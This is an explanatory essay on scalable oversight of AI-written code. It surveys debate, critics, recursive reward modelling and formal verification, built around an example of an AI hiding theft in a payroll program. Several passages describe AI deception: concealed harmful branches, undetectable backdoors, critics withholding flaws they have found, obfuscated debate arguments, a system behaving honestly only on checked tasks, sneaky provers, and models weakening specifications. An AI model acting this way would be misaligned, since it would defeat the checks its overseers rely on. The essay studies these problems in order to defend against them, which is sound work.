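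The jury evidence is thin. As another reader objected, courts may explain the criteria badly, or jurors may understand the criteria and ignore them.

In his last reply to Wentworth, Christiano put their dispute in a form that people could investigate. They can test whether anyone is able to deliberately produce flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm, or that only an expert can confirm, without having to find a flaw that is impossible to confirm. In software, people can also settle arguments by demonstration. If Alice says that a program is vulnerable and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can attack the program to show them. Christiano had looked at some results from a contest in hiding malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought that laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once someone had pointed them out.

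Christiano's argument is better than Wentworth's for code, because a working attack convinces even people who couldn't have found it or understood how it works that the code is flawed. Wentworth's worry about unseen counterexamples is stronger when nobody can safely demonstrate the problem, as with a plan that would do all its harm at once, at the end.

### When the reports stop

Another reader then asked Christiano a question that was still open when he left. Suppose an AI system reports a problem, people fix it and ask for another, and this repeats until the system reports none. People wanted to know whether the code does what they intend, and the reader could not see how a series of confirmed problems could establish that. The reader added that it is trivial to remove only the false alarms or only the missed cases, but much harder to remove both.

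An AI system's silence about a program can be good evidence that the program is safe, but how good depends on the system's recall, the share of harmful programs it finds. Suppose one program in ten contains concealed harm and the system never raises a false alarm. If it finds 75% of the harmful programs, a program it doesn't flag has a 2.7% chance of being harmful, down from 10%. If it finds only 10% of them, the chance is still 9.1%, so its silence is almost no evidence of safety. People can't tell the two cases apart from the reports alone, because in both they see a stream of genuine flaws and then no more reports. A test with deliberately planted flaws, as Leike proposed, could distinguish them.

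Another commenter thought the dispute mixed two claims that are probably both true. The first is that doing something for all inputs is harder than doing it for one, and the second is that finding an important example is harder than confirming that it is important. That seems right. Wentworth relies mainly on the first claim and Christiano on the second, and an evaluator needs to know which one applies to her situation.

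Wentworth's best guess in a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, was that Christiano thinks verifying solutions is generally "easy" in some sense, which is a stronger claim than that it is easier than generating them. Christiano's comments in the earlier thread don't go that far. He agreed that in plenty of cases checking is not easier than making, and doubted only how much those cases matter.

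### When the overseer is smarter and still cannot tell

Christiano had himself raised one of the more awkward difficulties for oversight some years earlier, called the informed oversight problem. *Informed oversight*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes the problem for an overseer who is smarter than the system being trained. Leike had claimed that people with AI assistance have an advantage over similarly smart generators, so a smarter overseer should have little trouble.

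The system learns to get high scores from the overseer, so training works as intended only if the overseer's score estimates the output's real value as well as the system itself could. Even a smarter overseer can fail to do this, because the system may have reached its output through reasoning that the overseer never did.

One of Arbital's examples is a large sudoku with many solutions. The system solves it and hands over only part of its solution. The overseer wants to reward partial solutions that can be completed. She can solve the puzzle too, but most of her solutions don't match the part she was given, so she can't tell whether that part can be completed.

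Another example is a system that draws pictures of cats. The overseer wants pictures without hidden messages, but she can't tell which pictures contain one, so she has to give clean and tampered pictures the same score. Training then doesn't discourage the messages.

Arbital restates both cases with a one-way function, such as the hashing on Leike's list of exceptions. Suppose the overseer wants strings that the function produces from inputs beginning with 111. The system can choose such an input and compute the output instantly, but the overseer sees only the output and can't work back to the input. Now suppose she wants strings that the function does not produce from any such input. An honest system would produce a random string, and she couldn't distinguish it from a forbidden one.

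A comment on the entry says these cases differ in the same way as NP and coNP. For the sudoku and the first string, the system can justify its answer by revealing the full solution or the starting point, and the overseer can easily reward it for that. For the cat picture and the second string, a short proof can show that the output is bad, but none can show that it is good, and being smarter doesn't change this. Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors proved a related result in 2022. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in some machine-learning models that no efficient test will detect.

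Arbital discusses letting the overseer see the system's thoughts along with its output. She would then have all the system's information, but she would also need to understand how it thinks. For the second string, she could instead require the system to generate its output in a provably random way, but the entry describes this as unlikely to help with very different problems. A payroll program, for example, can't be random.

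The comment also observes that a single proof rarely settles a realistic case. There will be many arguments for and against an output, and the overseer will have trouble getting the arguments against it. The overseer could reward the system for useful information about its own output, but if the system also chooses the output, it will start choosing outputs because there is a lot to reveal about them.

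## The case for giving the evaluator AI critics

A critic is an AI system that points out flaws in an output so that a person can check them. Christiano expected AI systems and people to divide the work this way, and Leike relies on the same division. In a 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he said that people are not good at finding all the bugs in code, but that confirming a bug is much easier once somebody names the line and an input that triggers it.

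Searching the payroll program for a theft could take an engineer weeks. If a critic reports that the routine for old file formats sends money to an account whose number is written into the code, she can confirm it in minutes. This helps only if the critic finds the theft and reports it, so people need a way to train critics even when they cannot fully judge the critics' work.

### Recursive reward modelling on a codebase

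In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed training AI systems in stages. In ordinary reward modelling, a second model learns to predict people's ratings, so people don't have to rate every output. In recursive reward modelling, people judge harder work with help from assistants they have already trained on easier work.

One of the paper's examples is a fantasy novel, which takes too long to read every time the system needs a rating. Assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess how the characters develop, and the user rates the novel with their help. Code could work in a similar way. Leike's talk divides tasks into levels, which might look like this for the payroll program:

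| Level | What the AI system does | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explains a 50-line routine, or reports a simple bug with an input that triggers it | A person alone |
| 2 | Writes the payroll program, or a complicated test that demonstrates a bug in it | A person with level-1 assistants |
| 3 | Writes the company's entire accounting system | A person with level-2 assistants |

At level 1, a person can compare the explanation with the 50 lines or run the program on the suggested input. Once the level-1 assistants are reliable, she uses them to judge the payroll program, which she could not judge alone.

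Some bugs are so intricate that demonstrating them takes a complicated test, which may also contain bugs. Leike would treat checking the test as a level-2 task, with another assistant looking for bugs in it. The judging must never be circular, with two systems approving each other's work. However many levels there are, the chain has to end in tasks that people can judge unaided.

People also have to decide which aspects of the work to check, and the list must be complete. Suppose the assistants check the pay calculations, the speed and the tests, but nobody checks where money can go. Training then does nothing to stop the generator from adding code that steals money. Leike and colleagues suggest that one system could propose the list and another could point out what is missing.

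They also don't show whether errors grow from one level to the next. If each level gives the right verdict 95% of the time, and a wrong verdict makes every verdict above it wrong, the final verdict after five levels is right only about 77% of the time. Training assistants to look for each other's mistakes could reduce the errors, if the assistants don't all make the same ones.

In the talk, Leike worried most about knowing when to trust an assistant. A system might learn to tell, better than its overseers can, which tasks they are able to check. It could then do honest work on those tasks and anything at all on the rest. Leike said he did not know how people would reliably work out the level of a task.

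### What critics added in 2022

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, including Leike, tested the first step of this scheme in an early experiment, reported in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They asked whether a model's criticisms help people find flaws, using summaries instead of code. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. They trained a language model on human examples to write these summaries and criticise them.

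Each question had three summaries: one written by the model, an honest one written by a person, and a misleading one written by the same person, with a flaw meant to be hard to detect. Six other people reviewed one summary each, so that every summary had one reviewer who worked alone and one who saw eight criticisms from the model. The reviewers had no time limit.

Reviewers with help listed about 50% more flaws than reviewers without it. On the model's own summaries, they found something to criticise 78% of the time, compared with 54% for reviewers without help. They also rated those summaries lower, at an average of 4.9 out of 7 compared with 5.6.

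Those figures could mean that reviewers accepted bad suggestions. The misleading summaries provide a better test, because their writers knew what they had hidden. Reviewers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the critic's help and 27% without it, give or take about five points each. The writers considered 71% of the criticisms from assisted reviewers valid, compared with 73% from unassisted ones. The critic therefore helped reviewers find more of the deliberately hidden flaws, with little or no loss of precision.

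The result is encouraging, but reviewers still missed more than half of the hidden flaws on a task that took them around ten minutes at most. People had hidden those flaws, so the experiment does not show how well a critic would do against flaws hidden by an equally capable model.

People who compared two criticisms agreed with each other about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared two summaries, which also counts against the idea that criticisms are easy to judge. Critics may be more useful for code, because people have less room to disagree about an input that crashes a program than about whether a summary's omission matters. OpenAI later trained a critic for code, called CriticGPT.

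Leike's proposal to measure evaluators with planted flaws uses a similar design. Researchers randomly show each reviewer either the original output or the flawed version, and compare reviewers who have an assistant with those who don't. A member of his audience pointed out that an assistant might notice signs of tampering without recognising the flaw. Noticing tampering would be useless if the generator had written the flaw into its code from the beginning.

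### Flaws that a model detects but does not report

A critic may also detect a flaw but not report it. The discriminator-critique gap is the difference between how well a model can detect flawed answers and how well it can point out what is wrong with them.

Saunders and colleagues measured the gap by having a model write two answers to the same question, then choosing between them in two ways. First, they asked the model how likely each answer was to contain a flaw and kept the one it rated less likely. Second, they had the model criticise both answers, asked people to judge how serious the criticisms were, and kept the answer with the less serious criticism. If the first method picks better answers, the model's judgement of whether an answer is flawed contains information that its criticisms leave out.

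The first method did better on summaries, by about the same margin for small and large models. On four artificial tasks with known answers, it did better on logic puzzles but worse on addition and reading comprehension. So the gap depends on the task, and there was no clear sign that larger models would close it.

A gap can appear even when the model isn't hiding anything. The model may recognise the style of a careless writer and guess that the summary is flawed without noticing a particular flaw, or it may be unable to put the problem into words. A critic that deliberately kept quiet could also produce a gap. Leike thought a model would find it very hard to hide its knowledge from the yes-or-no test, because training pushes it to use anything that helps it predict the right answer.

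In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he called the gap surprisingly small. OpenAI had since struggled to find a clear example of it, even on a set of code made for the purpose, but he was worried that the gap did not shrink as models grew. The small gap is good news about the models of 2022, but much weaker evidence about a later model that has a reason not to report flaws it finds.

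### Two systems arguing before a judge

Debate gives an AI critic a reason to point out flaws. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a zero-sum game in which two AI systems each answer a question. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a person decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Developers would train both systems on many such games, so a system that hid a flaw would face an opponent that gained by exposing it.

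The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues said that only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting.

Suppose a system called Alice has written the payroll program and claims that it can pay only accounts on the company's approved list. Her opponent, Bob, claims that it contains a harmful branch, meaning code that does harm and runs only under certain conditions. He argues that the routine for old file formats can pay an account that isn't on the list. Alice replies that the routine always calls a function that checks the list first. Bob answers that this function skips the check for records with a certain date code, and he names the line. The judge reads that line and a few around it. Bob wins if the function skips the check, and otherwise Alice wins.

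The judge reads perhaps ten lines. Bob could have raised dozens of other points, but he had to commit to one argument and would have lost if it failed. A debate can be short because it follows only the argument the debaters consider decisive.

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to work out how much this could help a judge. They modeled the human judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. Such an algorithm can settle the questions in P alone, and those in NP if one system supplies witnesses. They proved that a suitable judge can settle any question in PSPACE if two debaters play perfectly and the number of statements they make grows polynomially with the length of the question.

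The proof uses the fact that every PSPACE question can be restated as a board game between Alice and Bob. If Alice's claim is true, she always has a winning statement, and if it is false, Bob always has a winning reply. A written proof would have to cover every reply Bob could make, but a debate follows only one line of play.

The theorem also covers the claim that a program has no flaw, which may have no short proof. Alice claims that no input makes the program steal, and Bob has to name one that does. If Bob plays perfectly and still fails, no such input exists.

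Debate can also make a long computation quicker to check. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the result of a program that runs for a billion steps. Alice describes the state of the program halfway through, Bob chooses the half in which he thinks she made a mistake, and they repeat this with the half he chose. After 30 rounds, they are arguing about a single step, which the judge can check.

Perfect play is a very strong assumption because it gives both debaters unlimited computing power. A real Bob might fail to name a harmful input because he couldn't find it. Irving and colleagues called their results analogies and did not expect practical AI systems to handle everything in PSPACE.

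### Testing whether debate helps the judge

Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that recognised digits from a few pixels, and two systems tried to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about what a pixel showed, which made the judge's job easier than judging an argument made in words.

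Later experiments used more realistic questions. Several studies had human debaters argue about subjects such as physics problems and film reviews, and Saunders and colleagues described the results as generally mixed. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, were somewhat more positive about work from 2023 and 2024, which mostly used language models as both debaters and judges. They saw some signs that debate made judgements more accurate on standard datasets. These results are modest, and finding a well-hidden theft in a large program is a much harder test.

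The earlier experiments with people also revealed a way for a dishonest debater to win, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem.

### A flaw that neither debater can locate

In an obfuscated argument, a dishonest debater breaks a false claim into smaller claims so that nobody can tell which of them is false. The standard example concerns prime numbers.

Suppose Alice claims that a number about 600 digits long is prime, but it is the product of two 300-digit primes. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows she is wrong, because the Miller-Rabin test can quickly show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. But the rules require him to choose the range where she is wrong, and nobody knows a practical way to find it. If he picks a range without a factor, he loses. If he guesses correctly, she divides that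 range into ten smaller ones, and he has to guess again.

Alice doesn't know the factors either, so she can win without being more skilled than Bob. The same trick could work with a hashed reference number in the payroll program, if Alice divided the possible numbers into ranges and claimed that none contains a trigger. Bob would do better to ignore the ranges and object to the hash itself.

Leike gives a similar reply to the example about primes. People can learn how the Miller-Rabin test works and accept its result as evidence, so under recursive reward modelling a critic can refute Alice without finding a factor. This answers the example well, and it shows that some obfuscated arguments succeed only because the rules make Bob respond within the argument Alice chose.

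Leike thought the harder case was a model that makes reliable intuitive judgements but cannot support them with evidence. For example, a system that predicts biological processes very well might design a new drug but be unable to explain why it is safe. Even with an equally capable assistant, people could not tell whether to approve the drug, and trials might miss side effects that appear slowly. Leike conceded that recursive reward modelling would not work well here unless people could accept the risks of learning from real outcomes. His rule of discarding unsupported work could lead them to reject a good drug.

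He expected this problem to show up as a discriminator-critique gap, since the model can detect something that it cannot explain. Because OpenAI had found so little of that gap, he thought the hardest obstacles to alignment lay elsewhere. That inference is reasonable for ordinary work but less convincing for concealed harm, because a dishonest generator can deliberately choose an obfuscated argument, even if such arguments rarely arise by accident.

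### What doubly-efficient debate proves

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest system can win without unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her work, Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the honest debater needs only a little more computation than the work takes, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the work.

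Alice could not use her trick with the primes here, because she would have to write out a complete argument that a person could check given enough time. A list of every possible factor of a 600-digit number would be too long to write. Once she has written out the steps, Bob can go through them and find a false one.

This requirement is also the protocol's main weakness. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out that for a large program, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Some correct AI answers may have no such explanation that people could follow.

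The proof also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately and that those judgements are a sound guide to the truth. The 2023 paper leaves open what happens if people are consistently wrong about certain questions. A dishonest debater could build its argument on those questions.

People's judgements also vary, and small errors can add up over a long argument. The protocol for this case therefore depends on how much a small shift in people's judgements can change the final answer. If the answer shifts by no more than the judgements do, the number of judgements needed stays the same as the work gets longer, which is all that matters for the theorem. But the published protocol sets that number at about 20 million for the disputed step, and it would have to be much smaller for anyone to use the protocol.

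*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies how much of a debate the judge has to read. For a computation with about a million simple logical operations, 23 bits are enough. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which operation Bob disputes, and three more to check its two inputs and its output. The result again assumes all-powerful debaters, and a real judge would have to understand what the bits meant. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops doubly-efficient protocols that use a single AI system in place of two debaters.

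### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol in the 2025 paper, deals with obfuscation without requiring Alice to write everything out. She still divides her claim into smaller ones, but Bob now estimates how likely each one is to be true instead of having to say which is false. Alice then chooses a claim where she thinks his estimate is too high or too low, and they debate that claim in the same way, until they reach one that a person can judge. Alice's reward is larger the further off Bob's estimate is, as long as she is right about the direction.

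Suppose one of Alice's ten ranges contains a factor and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each of her ten claims a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably choose a true claim, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she then divides that claim's range into ten, his estimates in the next round will be off by about one point. Alice therefore gains very little from a flaw she can't locate herself.

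The paper compares this to code review. Reviewers often find it hard to identify a bug directly, but they can estimate from the code's structure where bugs are likely and ask for tests of those parts. Alice has to supply enough tests to make Bob's doubts unreasonable. If her code fails in a way neither can find, Bob can give her claims low probabilities, and she has no reliable way to show he is wrong.

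Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee for each side. Whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy, requiring computation comparable to hers, that limits her average reward according to how often her answers are correct. An honest Alice can earn a guaranteed average reward whatever Bob does, provided that she can answer all the smaller questions and that her way of dividing up the problem is stable. A division is stable if small changes in the probabilities of the parts cannot greatly change the overall answer.

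An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and the current version's last three authors found and fixed the error. This is a small piece of evidence about Leike's claim that alignment research is easy to judge. Experts caught the mistake, but only after the paper was public.

The guarantees also have practical limits. Bob's computation grows quickly with the number of claims in each round. Ten claims multiply it by more than a billion, so Alice can divide her argument into only a few parts at a time. And a proof that Bob has a good strategy doesn't show that training will find it.

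Stability is the hardest condition to meet for concealed harm. An example of a stable claim is that most studies find a drug effective. If two-thirds of the studies support the drug, a few of them can turn out to be flawed without changing the conclusion. But a program is free of concealed harm only if every part of it is. If each of ten parts has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that the program is harmful can be as high as 10%. With a thousand parts, the same 1% chance for each could make harm almost certain.

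When the argument isn't stable, the protocol still protects the judge from a dishonest Alice, but an honest Alice may lose. The company would then reject sound code because nobody could defend it in a debate. Alice could improve her chances by designing the program so that its safety doesn't depend on every part. For example, the company's bank could also enforce the approved list of accounts.

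## The case for accepting only code that is easy to check

A company could accept only code designed that way. Critics and debates help an evaluator search whatever the generator submits. Under this rule, the generator must instead supply code together with evidence that a simple checker can confirm. The company rejects everything else, much as Christiano would reject a program that did not obviously halt.

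A company with this rule rejects any harmless program that has no short proof that it is harmless. But the company loses little if the generator can write another program that does the same job and has such a proof.

### A program that arrives with its proof

George Necula and Peter Lee introduced proof-carrying code in 1996. They wanted an operating system to run small programs from strangers, such as filters that sort network traffic, without constant safety checks slowing the programs down. The system publishes a safety policy, for example a rule about which parts of memory a filter may touch. Whoever writes a filter sends it with a proof that it obeys the policy, and the system checks the proof once before running the filter.

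Finding the proof may be hard, but checking it only requires confirming that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The check therefore doesn't depend on the author's honesty or skill. If somebody tampers with the filter, either the check fails or the altered filter still obeys the policy.

Formal verification means proving by machine-checked mathematics that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must and must not do. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a set of test problems for AI systems that write verified code, divides a verified program into a specification, an implementation and a proof. Here is a small piece of the payroll program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in checker:

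```
method NetPay(gross: int, deductions: int) returns (net: int)
  requires gross >= 0 && deductions >= 0
  ensures 0 <= net <= gross
{
  if deductions > gross { net := 0; }
  else { net := gross - deductions; }
}
```

The lines that start with "requires" and "ensures" are the specification. Whoever uses the routine must supply amounts that aren't negative, and the result must then lie between zero and the gross pay. The lines in braces are the implementation.

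Dafny turns the two into proof obligations, which are statements that must be true if the code meets its specification. This routine has one for each path through the code:

- If gross ≥ 0, deductions ≥ 0 and deductions > gross, then 0 ≤ 0 ≤ gross.
- If gross ≥ 0, deductions ≥ 0 and deductions ≤ gross, then 0 ≤ gross − deductions ≤ gross.

Dafny passes each obligation to a solver, a program that looks for numbers that fit the "if" part and break the "then" part. No such numbers exist here, so the result holds for every possible pair of amounts. If the generator had left out the test and always subtracted, the solver could have returned a witness to the flaw, such as a gross of 100 and deductions of 130, which give a net pay of −30.

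Dafny can complete a proof this simple without help. A proof about a loop usually needs an invariant, a statement that stays true each time the loop repeats. The generator supplies the invariant, and the checker confirms that it is true before the loop starts and that one more pass keeps it true. In Lean, a language that mathematicians also use, the author typically writes a series of commands that guide the checker through the proof.

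### What a proof leaves to trust

The specification may not express what people want. A routine that always returns zero would also meet the specification above, but nobody would get paid. The company could add that net pay must equal gross pay minus deductions, or zero if the deductions are larger. That would rule out the routine that always returns zero, but the specification would then be nearly a copy of the code.

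A bug in the checker could let a false proof through, so designers try to keep the part that checks proofs small enough for people to examine. Proof languages also contain commands that make the checker accept a claim without proof, which are useful for unfinished work. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) had to screen AI-written proofs for these commands. They also stopped the models from replacing a specification with one that is always true.

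The compiler can introduce a flaw when it translates the proven source code into machine instructions. Every proof also assumes a description of the hardware, which may not match the machine that runs the program.

Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, show how much can depend on that description. They used a solver to look for inputs that trigger security flaws in 3,500 pieces of AI-written code, and reported 1,055 proven flaws. One common flaw was a line that reserves memory for a list by multiplying the number of items by the size of each. With 32-bit arithmetic, the result for a list of 1,073,741,825 four-byte items wraps around to four bytes, so the program writes far beyond the memory it has reserved. The proof is correct for the machine they assumed, but on a typical 64-bit machine the multiplication gives the right answer, so whether the flaw is real depends on where the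 code runs. Blain and Noiseux also founded the company behind the tool, which is another reason to treat the total with caution.

### A kernel and a compiler

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the part of the system that controls memory and access to the hardware. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported that they had proved about 8,700 lines of its C code correct. The proof was around 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including work on tools that other projects could reuse, compared with 2.2 person-years to design and write the kernel. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some 600 lines of low-level code were correct. Later work extended the proof to the compiled machine instructions.

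CompCert, a C compiler, removes one of those assumptions for other programs. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues proved that the instructions it produces behave as the source code prescribes. In 2009 Leroy reported that the work took three person-years and 42,000 lines, about three-quarters of which were proof.

Two years later, Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers by feeding them random programs, and reported more than 325 bugs to the compilers' developers. They found wrongly translated code in every other compiler they tested, but none in the verified core of CompCert. They did find errors in parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover. One occurred because CompCert's description of a processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. This is strong evidence that proofs prevent the errors they are meant to prevent, and that the remaining errors are in the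 parts people trust without proof.

At seL4's rate, verifying a million lines of code would take about 2,300 person-years, which is why companies have used formal verification for only a tiny fraction of software. But most of the labour on seL4 went into the proofs, and an AI that generates code could also write the proofs needed to get it accepted.

### What AI systems can prove about code

Bursuc and colleagues gave nine language models formal specifications and asked for a program and a proof. They call this vericoding, in contrast to "vibe coding" from a description in ordinary language. Their benchmark has 12,504 specifications written in Dafny, Lean or Verus (a tool for verifying Rust code). On most tasks, a model had five attempts and saw the checker's error messages after each failure. The main results left out tasks that failed quality checks and a large set of tasks with weak specifications.

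| Language | Best single model | At least one of the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 27% |

Only the last column matters to a company with a reliable checker. The company can run all nine models and keep any program that passes, so a wrong attempt wastes only computing time. Without a checker, somebody would have to work out which of the nine programs to trust.

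The models wrote programs easily but had difficulty proving them correct. Proofs were harder in Verus than in Dafny, partly because Verus checks Rust code. Rust's numbers have a maximum size, so a proof must also show that no sum exceeds it. For arithmetic on numbers too long for a single machine word, 48% of the Dafny tasks were solved by at least one model, compared with only 5% of the Verus tasks.

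Models have improved quickly on an older test, in which they complete the proof for an existing Dafny program. The best result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% for a single model in 2025, and to 96% for all the models together. Newer models probably do even better.

These programs are small, though. Bursuc and colleagues say their tasks typically take under 100 lines to solve, and most require a single function. Longer solutions failed more often. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis, also uses a benchmark of proofs from an existing code repository, where a proof can depend on definitions elsewhere in the project.

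Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, applied AI-written proofs to a complete piece of working software, the minimalist framework PocketFlow. AI agents act through PocketFlow, for instance by calling tools. An AI pipeline wrote the specification, modelled the framework's behaviour and proved in Dafny that the framework enforces a policy on the agent's actions. The proof treats the agent as a source of arbitrary requests, so it holds however skilled or hostile the agent is. It covers only rules that the framework can enforce using a request, its details and the framework's own records. These could include a rule against sending files to outside addresses, but not a rule against giving bad advice.

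### Is the specification as hard as the program?

Sceptics of formal verification often object that stating precisely what a program should do takes as much work as writing it. The net-pay routine supports this objection, since its full specification repeats the code in other words. A full specification of the payroll program would need every tax band, every rule about people who start or leave mid-month, and a rounding rule for each sum. Anyone who specified one of these wrongly would have a proof that the program makes the same mistake. The main specification of seL4 was about 4,900 lines long, more than half the length of its C code.

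Bursuc and colleagues found a similar problem when they inspected a sample of successful solutions. Roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. In about a quarter of these successes, the models had proved something other than what the benchmark's designers intended. AI systems did the translations, so having an AI system write the specification doesn't remove the difficulty.

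The objection is weaker where a result is easier to describe than to produce. In one of the benchmark's tasks, the model has to write the add and remove operations for a heap, a data structure that gives quick access to its smallest or largest item. But the property it has to prove is short: removing the items one by one must give a sorted list.

The objection also assumes that people want to specify everything. An evaluator who is worried about a particular harm can specify only that harm.

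| Specification | What somebody has to write | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every payslip is correct | All the pay and tax rules, perhaps at nearly the length of the program | A mistake in the rules, or a theft that leaves the payslips correct |
| Every payment goes to an account on the approved list | One condition on payments, and a rule about who may change the list | Overpaying an accomplice who works for the company |
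| The program never opens a network connection | A list of the operating-system calls that reach the network | Harmful data in a file that another program later sends |

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever open a network connection. But a checker can enforce the network rule by rejecting any program whose text contains a call that opens one, provided that the language doesn't let programs construct such calls while running. This also rejects programs that contain the call but never use it, though their authors can delete the call.

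A proof that payments go only to approved accounts would stop the theft that relies on the secret reference number, because the proof has to cover every possible number. The generator can make the proof succeed only by writing code that never pays an account outside the list.

The specification objection holds for full correctness but mostly fails for narrow safety rules, which can be far shorter than the program. However, somebody has to think of a harm before they can write a narrow rule against it. A generator with access to the rules can search for a harm that none of them covers, such as adding a little to one employee's overtime every month.

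### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose extending this approach from programs to the effects of AI systems on the world. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a world model describes what effects the system's outputs would have. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

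Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety each would provide if it worked. At level 1, a group of people judges the system by intuition. The network rule would belong at level 3, which consists of hand-written rules for limited properties. Level 7 encodes everything that people might want in every context. They agree that specifications become harder to write as a system's work becomes more open-ended. Formalising "never gives harmful advice" would take a very detailed world model, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it.

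The world model has attracted the most criticism. In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. He thinks that even if they did, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that proposals that depend on modelling human biology would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He broadly supports using AI to build verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. He thinks companies that built only such software instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

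Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. In their simplest example, the model has at most a small chance of being wrong at each step. Over many steps, this can leave even a plan with a perfect proof with a weak guarantee. If the chance is 0.1%, the plan is guaranteed to be safe with a probability of only about 37% after 1,000 steps (0.999^1000).

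Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. It wouldn't show that the models they need are possible, because people have to be able to trust the model behind a proof, and a dangerous system could predict the world well in a way that no person can inspect. They doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and understandable, and suggest that the verifier could instead allow for a range of things people might do and require safety in every case.

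Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, and it helps most when the assumptions are few. To prove that a program pays only approved accounts, the verifier needs the rules of a programming language and an operating system, which people designed and can write down, whereas proving that a new drug is safe would require a model of the human body. The critics' case is much weaker against the first kind of proof, which is the only kind verified code needs.

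### Restricted languages and simpler code

A company can make code easier to check without asking for proofs. In 2006 Gerard Holzmann of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory proposed ten rules for safety-critical code. They forbid functions that call themselves, require every loop to have a fixed upper limit that a tool can confirm, and limit each function to about a page. A program that follows the first two rules always stops, so the halting problem does not apply to it.

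Linux applies stricter limits to eBPF programs, small programs that users can load into the running kernel. A checker rejects any program that it cannot show to be safe, and until 2019 it rejected all programs with loops. Programmers tolerate these limits because the accepted programs are useful and run fast. Attackers who can't get past the rules can look for mistakes in the checker instead, and security researchers have taken over Linux machines this way.

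For the payroll program, the company could have the generator write the pay rules in a small language that can only do arithmetic. A short program that people have reviewed would then make the payments. The generator's code could still calculate the wrong amount, but it could not send money itself, so the reviewer could concentrate on the arithmetic.

### Training a model to convince a weaker checker

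Much work has no formal specification, so people need explanations of it they can follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, an OpenAI study, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers to train a model to write solutions that a much weaker model could check.

Training rewarded the strong model, the prover, for convincing the weak model, the verifier. In the helpful role, the prover earned rewards for convincing it with correct solutions, and in the sneaky role, with wrong ones. In the main experiment, the verifier's initial training had used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. After each round, Kirchner and colleagues trained a new verifier on solutions that included the latest sneaky ones, so tricks that had worked were less likely to work again.

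OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives the example of a word problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In an early sneaky solution, five times nine is 36. In a later one, Shawna is five times as old as Aliya instead of three times, so she is 15 and her father is 75. The arithmetic in the later solution is correct, and the error is in the reading of the question, where a hurried checker is less likely to look.

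Kirchner and colleagues then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. When training rewarded only correct answers, the solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable, and people made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them. The helpful prover's solutions stayed as easy to judge as those from before training, but its performance improved only half as much as it did with training for correctness alone. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report it as 60% accuracy for the helpful prover, compared with 80% for training for correctness alone.

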